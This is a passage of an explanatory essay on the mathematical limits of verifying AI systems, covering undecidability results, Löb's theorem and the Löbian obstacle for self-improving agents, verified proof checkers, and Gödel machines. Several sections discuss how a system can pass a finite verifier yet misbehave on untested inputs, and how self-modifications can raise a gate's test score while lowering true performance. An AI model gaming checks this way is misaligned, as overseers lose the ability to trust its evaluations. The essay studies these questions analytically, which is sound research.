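The only statement a reasoner cannot prove may be one that nobody needs in practice. For example, a machine that used the standard axioms of set theory could solve every open problem in number theory before any person did and still be unable to prove those axioms consistent.

Turing suggested a way for machines to keep up with people even here, which Copeland calls the multi-machine picture. In this picture, a mind is equivalent to some machine at any one time, but becomes a different machine as it learns new methods of proof. A series of machines could match everything the mind will ever do, though no single machine does. An AI system could develop the same way by adopting new axioms, but somebody would need a reason to trust each one.

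Panigrahy and Sharan openly assume accuracy by building it into their definition of trust, whereas Lucas and Penrose assumed that people could recognise a consistent system. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can outdo every machine.

### Rice's and Trakhtenbrot's theorems

Gumbau Mezquita asks what people can prove about a general reasoner, rather than what the reasoner itself can prove. The argument defines an artificial general intelligence as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm for certifying the safety of such systems can be all of sound, complete and fast enough to use.

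If the systems can receive unlimited inputs, the conclusion follows from Rice's theorem. Real hardware is finite, and Gumbau Mezquita answers that objection with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures. These are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as a queue with the relation "stands ahead of". The statement "there is a last member" is true of every finite queue but false of the whole numbers, which form an infinite queue. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide which statements are true in all finite structures, or even list all such statements.

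His proof turns each program into a statement that describes a complete record of its run. The first line of the record gives the starting state, each later line follows from the one before, and the last line shows that the program has halted. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the program halts, so the negation of this statement is true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever. A procedure that listed all these truths would identify every program that runs forever, and running the programs identifies those that halt. Together, the two procedures would solve the halting problem.

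Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware and environments. An algorithm can check one fixed configuration exhaustively, though in the worst case this would take far too long. No algorithm can check all configurations at once.

This rules out an algorithm that correctly judges every statement, but mathematicians often prove particular statements about all finite structures. For example, every finite queue has a last person, because moving back from anyone in the queue never reaches the same person twice and so must end. Chan's proof that the AKS primality test is correct covers numbers of every length. A verifier that accepts a system only if it comes with a proof can be sound and fast, but it is incomplete, so it will reject some safe systems.

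Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and its drawback, which is that an AI system could not take safe actions whose safety proofs were too long. This would reduce the system's capability, but the theorems do not establish by how much.

A system that can carry out any computation can still be verified. The seL4 kernel runs whatever programs its users load, yet its developers proved that information cannot flow where the security policy forbids it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026) also argues from Gödel and Turing that sufficiently expressive AI systems must behave unpredictably. Some behavior of a computer running seL4 is unpredictable in this sense, such as whether an arbitrary program on it will ever finish, but other properties of the same computer can still be proved.

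### Supervisors and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can pass any verifier that tests a finite number of inputs and still misbehave on others. If the verifier tests the numbers from 0 to 1,000, for example, a system can behave correctly on all of them and wrongly on 1,001. If the verifier later adds more tests, the system can change too and misbehave on the next untested number.

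The theorem's definition covers only verifiers that judge a system by its outputs, though Gumbau Mezquita presents the result as a limit on every verifier that a computer could run. A proof checker instead examines an argument about the code. The invariant for the earlier division program takes one line, and the proof based on it covers every pair of permitted inputs without anyone running the program.

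Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding a more capable AI system as a supervisor would not solve the problem. A supervisor that could follow everything a general system does would have to be equally general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a reasonable objection to having one AI system vouch for another without evidence, but it does not apply when the supervised system has to supply proofs. Con-leche is far simpler than Claude, yet it checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Claude had already done the harder work of finding it.

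Gumbau Mezquita considers self-modifying systems in which a fixed rule turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule will preserve that program's safety status. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its safety status under the rule is a property of the program's behaviour.

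Developers could choose a rule that never makes a safe program unsafe, such as one that adopts a change only if it comes with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply to suitably restricted rules, but notes that the restriction reduces the system's ability to improve itself.

### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues also start from Rice's theorem but conclude that developers should build only systems that are certain to halt. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts, because each layer performs a fixed amount of computation. In principle, someone could then test every possible input, but even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible versions, too many to test in practice.

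Melo and colleagues therefore prefer an output filter of the kind described earlier, in which a second program, the judge, checks whether each output is acceptable. Filtering slows the system, and the default that replaces a rejected output may be less useful than the network's answer. The hardest part is writing a judge whose criteria match what people want.

A loop with no limit can undo the guarantee. A language model produces its text one small piece at a time and might never produce the marker that ends it, so developers limit the length. But an AI agent calls the model repeatedly, and if this outer loop has no limit, the agent might never produce a final output for the judge to test.

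Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, or a reward that falls over time until continuing is no longer worthwhile. The counter guarantees halting because the code enforces it. A falling reward only gives the agent an incentive to stop, so developers would still have to prove that the agent responds to it.

Halting makes a system's safety decidable, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't make the system safe or practical to check. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a manageable number of steps. A computer performing a trillion steps a second would need about 38,000 years to complete them, although a million such computers could finish in two weeks. Panigrahy and Sharan's version with a time limit shows that, for some programs, an accurate system needs almost as long to predict the result as running the program to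 the limit would take.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that the guarantee must still hold however the system modifies itself. A filter can provide such a guarantee for properties that a program can test by examining outputs. If the filter stays fixed and the system cannot alter or bypass it, the same proof covers every later version of the system.

The two papers therefore disagree less about mathematics than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that no algorithm can judge every system, but that people may be able to verify a particular one. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a general system needs a guarantee that covers unrestricted changes, while Melo and colleagues would restrict the changes.

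### Building a program together with its proof

The usual reply to arguments from undecidability is that developers do not have to verify arbitrary programs. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro wrote that people often cite the halting problem to argue that general software cannot be verified, but that he and Tegmark want to design systems to be verifiable from the start.

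Experience supports this reply. The seL4 and CompCert teams wrote their programs with proofs in mind and succeeded in verifying them. Claude also helped prove properties of xv6 and of many open-source libraries whose developers had not planned for verification. Programmers usually have some reason to expect their code to work, and a person or AI system writing a proof can often make that reason precise.

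The reply also holds for general reasoning, at least within mathematics. A program could generate every possible string of symbols, check each one with con-leche, and output a theorem whenever con-leche accepts the string as its proof. If con-leche's soundness proof is right, this program would never output anything false. It would also eventually output every theorem for which con-leche would accept a proof, which includes a large share of known mathematics. No undecidability theorem prevents anyone from building and verifying such a reasoner.

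The program would be uselessly slow, but a developer could replace its string generator with Claude or any other system, and the soundness proof would still apply. But the developer would have no proof that the faster reasoner will succeed on any given problem. Legg's theorems show that competence cannot be proved for very general predictors.

The reply is weaker for a neural network that must act on its own outputs when no checker can assess them. Its developers have no line-by-line reasons to turn into a proof, so they would have to discover why the network works or replace it with a program they understand. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent either, but it implies that no automatic method will succeed for every network-like program training might produce, if the programs can use unlimited memory.

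### Does every safe system have a safety proof?

In the same discussion, Omohundro made the stronger claim that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. He based this on Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which concerns first-order logic, the standard language for axioms in mathematics. A model of a set of axioms is any structure in which they are all true. The theorem is that any statement true in every model of the axioms can be proved from them.

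This is compatible with the incompleteness theorems because most interesting sets of axioms have more than one model. The ordinary whole numbers are a model of Peano arithmetic, but it also has nonstandard models, which contain infinitely large "numbers" as well. Peano arithmetic cannot prove a statement that is true of the ordinary numbers but false in a nonstandard model. Goodstein's theorem is one such statement.

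A safety property can lack a proof for the same reason. Suppose a program checks every possible proof in Peano arithmetic and opens the floodgates of a dam if it finds a contradiction. Mathematicians are almost certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the gates will stay shut. By the second incompleteness theorem, however, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they will. In some nonstandard models, an infinitely large number encodes a "proof" of a contradiction, and the gates open in those models.

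Set theory can prove that this program is safe, but no single formal system can do so for every safe program. Suppose a system proved only true statements and had a safety proof for every program that never opens the gates. To test a program, we could run it while searching for its safety proof. Eventually, either the program would open the gates or the search would find a proof. This procedure would decide the safety of every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

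Omohundro's claim holds for a computer with finite memory if the axioms describe the computer completely and the property concerns only the computer's own states.

The condition about models matters more once the system includes physical equipment. One participant in the discussion asked how anyone could prove that a cargo ship would not lose power and hit a bridge. If the axioms do not exclude a generator failure, some of their models contain one, so no one can prove from them that the ship will keep its power. Adding the axiom "the generator never fails" would make a proof possible but would not make the generator more reliable. Omohundro accepts that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, and proposes using them to bound how likely failures are and how much damage they can do.

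He also argues that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. This engineering claim does not depend on the completeness theorem. If it is right, most safe systems were made safe by someone who understood why they were safe, and that person's reasons are a good starting point for a proof.

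## Can a reasoner prove that a successor as strong as itself can be trusted?

A reasoner that acts only on proofs would need to prove that a new version of itself can be trusted before handing over control. If both versions use the same axioms, Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules out the most direct proof.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes elementary arithmetic, and let "provable" mean provable in T. Showing in T that its proofs of a statement P can be trusted means proving "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only if it also proves P.

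The proof uses three facts. If T proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable, by checking the proof. T can prove that this first fact holds. T can also prove that if "A" and "if A, then B" are both provable, so is B. Now suppose that T proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Gödel's method of self-reference makes it possible to write a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P".
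2. T can reason as follows. If S is provable, then "if S is provable, then P" is provable, because that is what S means. "S is provable" would be provable too. Together they would make P provable.
3. T assumes that if P is provable, then P. So T has now proved "if S is provable, then P".
4. That is S itself, so T has proved S.
5. T can therefore prove that S is provable, and with line 3 this gives P.

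If P is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". In other words, T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's theorem, which stops a reasoner from proving itself trustworthy, can also help two reasoners cooperate. Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, but a version of the theorem covers them too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states such a version, based on work by Andrew Critch, and applies it to a program called DupocBot. In a game where two players each cooperate or defect, DupocBot searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, it is easy to prove that if such a proof exists, both copies cooperate.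 For large enough *k*, the theorem then implies that the proof does exist, so both copies cooperate.

### Agents that act only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improving AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. The paper's agents take an action only after proving that it achieves a goal. A design "tiles" if its agents will approve successors of the same design, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor.

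In one example, an agent must make two registers, or memory cells, hold numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. If it finds the answer, 2 and 6, it can prove that writing these numbers achieves the goal. It can also approve a helper program that just writes 2 and 6, because it can work out exactly what the helper will do.

Now suppose the agent wants a successor that will find the numbers for itself. The agent does not know what the successor will write, so it has to argue more generally:

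1. The successor will write a pair of numbers only if it proves in T that they meet the goal.
2. If T proves that a pair meets the goal, then it does.
3. So whatever the successor writes will meet the goal.

Line 2 covers every pair, including 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15, not 12. The agent would therefore have to prove "if T proves that 3 and 5 meet the goal, then they do". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves that 3 × 5 = 12, which would make T inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

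For a goal this simple, the successor can check the numbers by adding and multiplying them before writing them, and the agent can prove that this test works without relying on what T proves. But if no program can test the result directly, as when the goal is that a dam's control system never opens the gates by mistake, the successor's proof is the only evidence.

An agent with stronger axioms can approve a successor with weaker ones. Let T+1 be T together with the axiom "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P. An agent that reasons in T+1 can use line 2 of the argument, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that reasons in T+1, because Löb's theorem applies to T+1 as well. Approving that successor requires T+2, which adds the corresponding axioms about T+1.

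| Agent's axioms | Successors it can approve by this argument |
|---|---|
| T+2 | Those using T+1 or T |
| T+1 | Those using T |
| T | None |

Each generation is weaker than the one before, and the chain ends at T. Starting at an infinite level does not prevent this. An agent could start with a system that trusts T+*n* for every whole number *n*, but its successor would have to use one particular *n*, and later generations would step down from there to T. Higher infinite levels fail too, because they correspond to ordinals, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, as the proof about Goodstein sequences also showed.

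The chain could be very long, though. T+10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few lines to define, and if T proves nothing false, neither does any system in the tower. An agent that started at T+10¹⁰⁰ and replaced itself a billion times a second would take 10⁹¹ seconds to run out of levels. A more awkward consequence is that an agent cannot rely in this way on another agent with the same axioms, or on a theorem it proved yesterday if it kept the result but not the proof.

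### Vingean reflection

A parent could do without the general argument if it could predict and check every action its successor will take, but then it would already be as clever as the successor and would gain little by building it. MIRI researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincing characters much more intelligent than himself. Similarly, Deep Blue's builders could not predict its moves against Kasparov but still had reason to expect good ones.

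Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares use the term Vingean reflection for reliable reasoning about a successor that is too clever to predict. In their abstract, in MIRI's *New report*, they argue that the usual theory of rational choice does not model such reasoning. In that theory, an agent compares the expected results of particular actions, so it must first work out what its successor would do. Proofs can be more abstract. The register argument, for example, does not specify which numbers the successor will choose.

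### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. One is Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which adds to the formal system a symbol κ that stands for some whole number that the system does not specify. The system may trust its own proofs, but only after replacing κ with κ − 1, and only if κ is greater than 0.

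Suppose a parent system's goal is to keep the gates of a dam shut for the next κ steps, and a successor will take over after one step. The successor will act only if it has proved that the gates will then stay shut for κ steps. The parent can trust that proof only for κ − 1 steps, but this is enough because the parent can check the first step itself. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, with the same axioms.

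The axioms are safe because they are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the trust rule never applies, so it cannot make any of the system's theorems false. If κ is 1, the rule only lets the system accept its theorems with κ replaced by 0, which are true by the previous step. The same reasoning covers 2, 3 and so on. People who understand this can conclude that the gates will stay shut for any given number of steps.

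The agent can never prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would trust every proof of a statement that does not mention κ, including "0 = 1", and Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent. This restricts its goals. It can guarantee that something bad will not happen during the next κ steps, because this is trivially true when κ = 0, but it cannot guarantee that something good will happen within κ steps unless it has already happened. For example, it could guarantee that the registers never hold a wrong answer, but not that they will ever hold the right one.

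In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver instead adds a predicate, "assertible", to the language of arithmetic. The enlarged system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. A parent system can therefore prove that its successor's conclusions are assertible, and its builder has to decide whether that weaker guarantee is good enough to act on. Weaver also mentions the simpler option of restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

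*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents for whom Löb's theorem cannot be derived. What they know is true and they never believe contradictions, but they do not always know whether they know something. Step 2 of Löb's proof requires that self-knowledge, because it moves from "S is provable" to "it is provable that S is provable". Such agents may be a realistic model of people, but they are a less useful model for a program that accepts a statement only when a proof checker does, because any system with enough arithmetic to describe the checker can prove that a successful check succeeded.

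Another possibility is to reason with probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an assignment of probabilities to statements can be almost exactly right about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it can give probability 1 to the claim that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, though not to the claim that it is exactly 0.7. The result shows that such an assignment is consistent, but not how to build an agent that has one, because no program can compute it.

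### Agents that maximise expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also replaces proof with probability. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance to modify that later self, the agent does not prefer to. The agents choose actions by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

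Most such agents would want to change themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of $45. But once the coin lands heads, the agent gains nothing by paying, so if it decides in the usual way, it will refuse. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself as an agent that pays.

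Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations, so it pays the $10. In one version, the agent chooses a plan that covers every possible observation. It never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is "fair", meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later self's choices, and because no real agent could plan for every situation at once.

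Dai's original version chooses one response at a time, which can cause problems of coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and loses its memory in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, although green would have been better. An agent that foresaw this would want to change itself. A theorem that the agent does not want to must therefore assume that such traps are absent, and the most informative of the paper's theorems makes five assumptions:

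| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A change fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response cannot be a further change |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a response in advance is worth as much as giving the same response freely |
| Action coordination | The response that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair of responses |
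| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its later choice of the best response to be worth at least as much as the best one it can identify now |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, but need not know what the rule will choose |

The proof compares making a change with leaving things alone. Under the fairness assumption, a change that forces some later response is worth the same as acting normally now and giving that response freely later, which cannot be worth more than the best available pair of responses. The other assumptions imply that the agent already expects its later self to do its part in a pair at least that good, so the change gains nothing.

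This argument respects the Vingean principle because the agent trusts a choice it cannot predict. But Demski and colleagues concede that the fourth assumption nearly breaks the principle, because the assumption is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe the limits on self-modification as severe and the results as mathematical sketches. They also lack a workable theory of agents that have not had time to think through what their own beliefs imply. Such an agent's earliest beliefs may be almost arbitrary, and so a poor basis for commitments.

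The theorem also does not show that an agent could safely hand over to a more capable successor, because the changes it covers commit the agent to a single response and cannot make the agent more intelligent. It shows that the agent has no positive reason to change itself, but the agent could still be indifferent to changing.

### Do real systems need such proofs?

Yudkowsky wanted the 2013 paper to turn part of a vague worry about self-modification into a precise problem that people could start to solve. When it appeared, he said it was neither a prediction that the Löbian obstacle would block AI nor a design for an actual system. In its summary of Fallenstein and Soares, MIRI likewise considers it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the work on the ground that proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

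Some critics doubted that even this was a sensible starting point. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that learning programs modify themselves all the time without running into Löb's theorem. A system that did need proofs could choose changes that are easy to verify. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and list every move between regions that the new version might make, even if the list also included some it would never make. A simple program could then check every path made up of these moves, and if none led to a bad region, the change would be safe. The system would miss changes that are safe but hard to prove safe, but Steinhardt did not think this would matter much.

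Fallenstein answered that the problem was the Löbian obstacle, not undecidability. A system that requires proofs may well manage without some safe changes, but the obstacle makes it reject even an especially simple one, a successor with the same requirements as its own. Fallenstein also thought that checking each design in detail would not work over a long series of improvements. The first system cannot check the design of the millionth, which a far more intelligent system will have built on principles the first does not understand. It has to reason that each system will build only safe successors because the system that built it did so. Steinhardt's proposal relies on a similar belief, that a change with a valid proof of safety is safe. People can believe this about a machine, but by Löb's theorem the machine cannot prove it about itself.

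Critics also noted that evolution produced people who plan, learn and trust their future selves without solving any such problem. Fallenstein replied that evolution did not require extreme reliability. Someone who relied on ordinary judgement to make a billion changes to their own mind might end up with very different values. If each change had a one-in-a-million risk of doing serious damage, about a thousand of them would.

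Experience has not settled this debate, because developers do not yet rely on such proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI agent proposes a change to its code or instructions and an automated gate, such as a set of tests, accepts or rejects it. The paper proves that no gate that always gives a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. The proof uses a program built to make the gate's verdict on it wrong, much like Panigrahy and Sharan's program G. The result still holds if the gate can make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time.

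Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for gates, this is close to Rice's theorem. They extend the result to a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, even if it can read the code that generates the list. They also show that the guarantees can be recovered if there is a fixed number of proposals and each runs for a limited time, because the gate can then try them all and pick one with a better score. But the guarantee then covers only the score in those limited runs. They construct a series of changes that each raise this score while lowering true performance. For instance, each new version might solve more problems within a test's one-minute limit while getting worse at problems that take an hour.

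*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also drops exact proof and requires only that a system trust its successor approximately and for a limited period. This avoids Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein's concern about long series remains because small errors can add up.

### Proof checkers that verify proof checkers

Developers of proof assistants have faced a practical form of the same problem, because a new proof checker is a successor to the old one. Jared Davis addressed it directly in Milawa, the theorem prover described in his 2009 dissertation at the University of Texas. Milawa starts with a small checker that accepts only elementary steps of logic, which makes proofs very long. A user can propose a new checker that accepts bigger steps, such as simplifying a whole formula at once. The user must first prove that every statement the new checker accepts also has a proof in elementary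 steps. If the old checker accepts the user's proof, the new checker takes over. Milawa goes through eleven checkers in this way.

Each checker in Milawa is as strong as the one before. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because Milawa proves only that the old checker could in principle have accepted anything the new one accepts, not that its theorems are true. Davis gave the program a rule that lets it replace a checker once it has such a proof. A successor approved this way can be much faster than its parent, but it cannot prove anything its parent could not have proved in principle. Somebody still has to trust the first checker and the replacement rule. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4 to prove that Milawa, down to the machine code that runs it, never proves a false statement.

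Researchers used the proof assistant HOL4 to verify a compiler for CakeML, a version of the programming language ML. They then ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, which produced machine code they could prove correct. The specification requires compiled code to do what the source code prescribes. It does not concern whether the theorems of a formal system are true, so a verified compiler can produce any number of successors without needing stronger axioms.

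Candle, a proof assistant built on CakeML, does need an extra assumption. A proof in HOL4 shows that every theorem Candle outputs is true, provided that there is a large enough universe of sets to give the logic its meaning. HOL4 could not prove this unconditionally because both programs use essentially the same logic. John Harrison met the same limit in 2006 when he used the proof assistant HOL Light to study its own logic. He could prove the logic consistent either by removing its axiom that an infinite set exists, or by keeping that axiom and adding a stronger one to the logic used for the proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tower uses the same two moves, weakening the successor or strengthening the parent.

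| System | What its developers proved | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Milawa's later checkers | They accept only what the first checker could accept | The first checker and the replacement rule are sound |
| Milawa as a whole | It never proves a false statement | HOL4 is sound, and its model of the processor is right |
| CakeML's compiler | Compiled code does what the source prescribes | The same |
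| Candle | Every theorem it outputs is true | The same, and a large enough universe of sets exists |

Lean's developers have pursued a similar aim. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about the checker. It took 59 minutes to check the Mathlib library, while the official kernel took 45. Carneiro hoped to use it to justify changes to the kernel before anyone adopts them. Lean4Lean can stop with an error if a calculation goes too deep, because Lean's rules allow some calculations that never end.

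As with con-leche, any soundness proof must assume more than Lean can prove, here ZFC with additional large infinite sets. The work has exposed an error in Carneiro's earlier proof that every expression in Lean has essentially one type. Carneiro still believes the result but now lists it as a conjecture. The proof that the checker is correct depends on this conjecture, though the argument for Lean's soundness can be made without it.

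As of January 2026, nobody had machine-checked the soundness argument, according to the POPL talk abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). Con-leche came with a machine-checked proof later that year.

Lean's developers also maintain a public site where anyone can submit an independent checker. Such a checker can expose a kernel bug only if it does not have the same bug. Lean4Lean had the same flaw that let through the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, because Carneiro had closely followed the official kernel's code so that a proof about Lean4Lean would also be evidence about the kernel.

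## How much improvement is lost if every self-change needs a proof?

Milawa's proofs show that each new checker accepts nothing it shouldn't, but they don't show that it is better than the old one. Other designs require a proof that a new program is faster or more useful before it can run. This requirement keeps out bad changes, but also good ones that the system cannot prove to be improvements.

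### Levin search

Leonid Levin published a universal search method in 1973. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of 221. The method runs every possible program in parallel, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a schedule for doing this. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets half of the remaining steps, program 3 gets half of what is left after that, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. If program 10 can find and check the factors in 1,000 steps, the whole search takes at most about a million steps.

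The search checks each answer, so nobody has to know which program is good or prove anything about it. The search is extremely slow, though, because Levin's version gives a program of *l* bits only a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time. If the best program is 100 bits long, the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as that program would alone. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant.

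Levin search fails when answers are hard to check. For example, it cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable, because there may be no short certificate.

### Hutter's algorithm

Marcus Hutter's algorithm checks programs instead of answers. The user supplies a program that is known to be right but may be slow, such as the schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers). Three processes then share the computer:

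1. One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all the proofs in a formal system. When it finds a proof that some program always gives the same output as the user's program, within a stated time limit, it adds that program and its limit to a list.
2. Another process, also with 10%, calculates each limit on the list for the current input and keeps track of the lowest.
3. The last process, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest limit for one step, then starts again and runs it for two steps, four, eight and so on. It changes programs whenever the list offers a better one, and stops when a program finishes.

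Hutter proved that, apart from some overhead, his algorithm takes at most five times the time limit of any program that provably solves the same problem within that limit. Restarts can multiply the work by four, and the process doing the work gets only 80% of the computer, so the total factor is 4/0.8 = 5. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a faster method takes a number proportional to *n*²·⁸¹. If a method that needs only about *n*² log *n* steps exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm will come within a factor of five of it on large enough matrices, even if no person discovers it.

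The overhead includes a constant number of steps for finding the proof, and this constant more than doubles with each extra bit of the proof's length. For a proof of just 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. A user with many inputs needs to run the search only once, because the list of programs can be reused, but no computer could complete that many steps. Hutter suggested that a better theorem prover could shrink the constant.

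Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another program is much faster. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by requiring proofs, but this also excludes correct programs that the formal system cannot prove correct. Hutter considered this a weak restriction for well-specified problems, since people who invent an algorithm for such a problem usually prove that it works. The algorithm does not help with poorly specified problems.

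The algorithm cannot be proved correct in the formal system it uses to check other programs, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. If that system were inconsistent, it would prove wrong programs correct, and the algorithm would run them. A proof that the algorithm always gives the right answer would therefore show that the system is consistent, and the system cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem.

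### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithm always searches for proofs in the same way, so it can never reduce its own enormous constant. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which might control a robot, and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The design has four parts:

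1. **Axioms.** These describe what each hardware instruction does, what code the machine starts with, how its environment may respond, and how to calculate its utility. One axiom might add 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input is 11.
2. **Proof searcher.** This runs programs that write proofs, sharing out the time much as Levin search does. The programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule or recording what is in the machine's memory. They therefore cannot write an invalid proof, just as a faulty tactic cannot create a false theorem in LCF.
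3. **Target theorem.** A program that writes proofs can also propose new code for the machine. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to this code at a stated time will give higher expected utility than carrying on with the present code.
4. **Switch.** If the searcher finds such a proof early enough, the machine runs the new code at the stated time. It cannot change its code in any other way.

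If the machine keeps its present code, it also keeps searching, so the value of keeping that code includes any better change it would find later. Suppose one change would raise the machine's total reward from 100 to 110, but if the machine waited a day, it would find another that raises it to 150. If making the smaller change now would rule out the larger one, the target theorem for the smaller change is false. Schmidhuber proved, in his global optimality theorem, that if the axioms are consistent, every change the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

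"Global" is a strong word for this result, because the comparison covers only what this machine's own searcher would find. A program that the searcher would never reach could be far better. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change.

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. If new code makes one part of the proof searcher twice as fast and changes nothing else, the machine loses only the brief time needed to install it. The proof has to show which choice is better, but not by how much. In Schmidhuber's example, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. The robot can prove that it should leave now without planning every detail of the route. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version in which the machine may make any change it can prove does no harm.

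### What a Gödel machine has to ignore

Schmidhuber acknowledged that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements that its axioms are too weak to justify. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove any target theorem. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs it cannot find with the time and memory it has.

Schmidhuber argued that even if Rice's theorem means only "trivial" improvements are provable, scientists find many results that are trivial in the theorem's sense important. The theorem also concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime will meet only finitely many events. Schmidhuber was not worried about the improvements that can't be proved, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

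But people routinely adopt improvements by testing them, without a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Whether a tool for running tests helps the agent depends on how its language model was trained, and a tool that helps one agent may hinder another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove that the tool would help. Requiring a proof of higher utility would therefore exclude nearly all the changes that developers want to make to a system built around a learned model.

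Schmidhuber argued that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers every later change that the present one affects. To prove such a theorem, the machine may have to trust proofs that its rewritten version has not yet found, so it could also run into the Löbian obstacle.

### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical Gödel machines "do not yet exist". Bas Steunebrink, who wrote *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) with Schmidhuber, then worked on building one. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview published by MIRI, Muehlhauser (2013) asked him how far the work had got.

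In Steunebrink's working system, Sleight, a program can inspect and change its own code and memory while it runs, stopping to do so at any of about 50 million points a second. A program can easily cripple itself this way, but it cannot crash the underlying system. Steunebrink therefore considered the problem of self-inspection solved.

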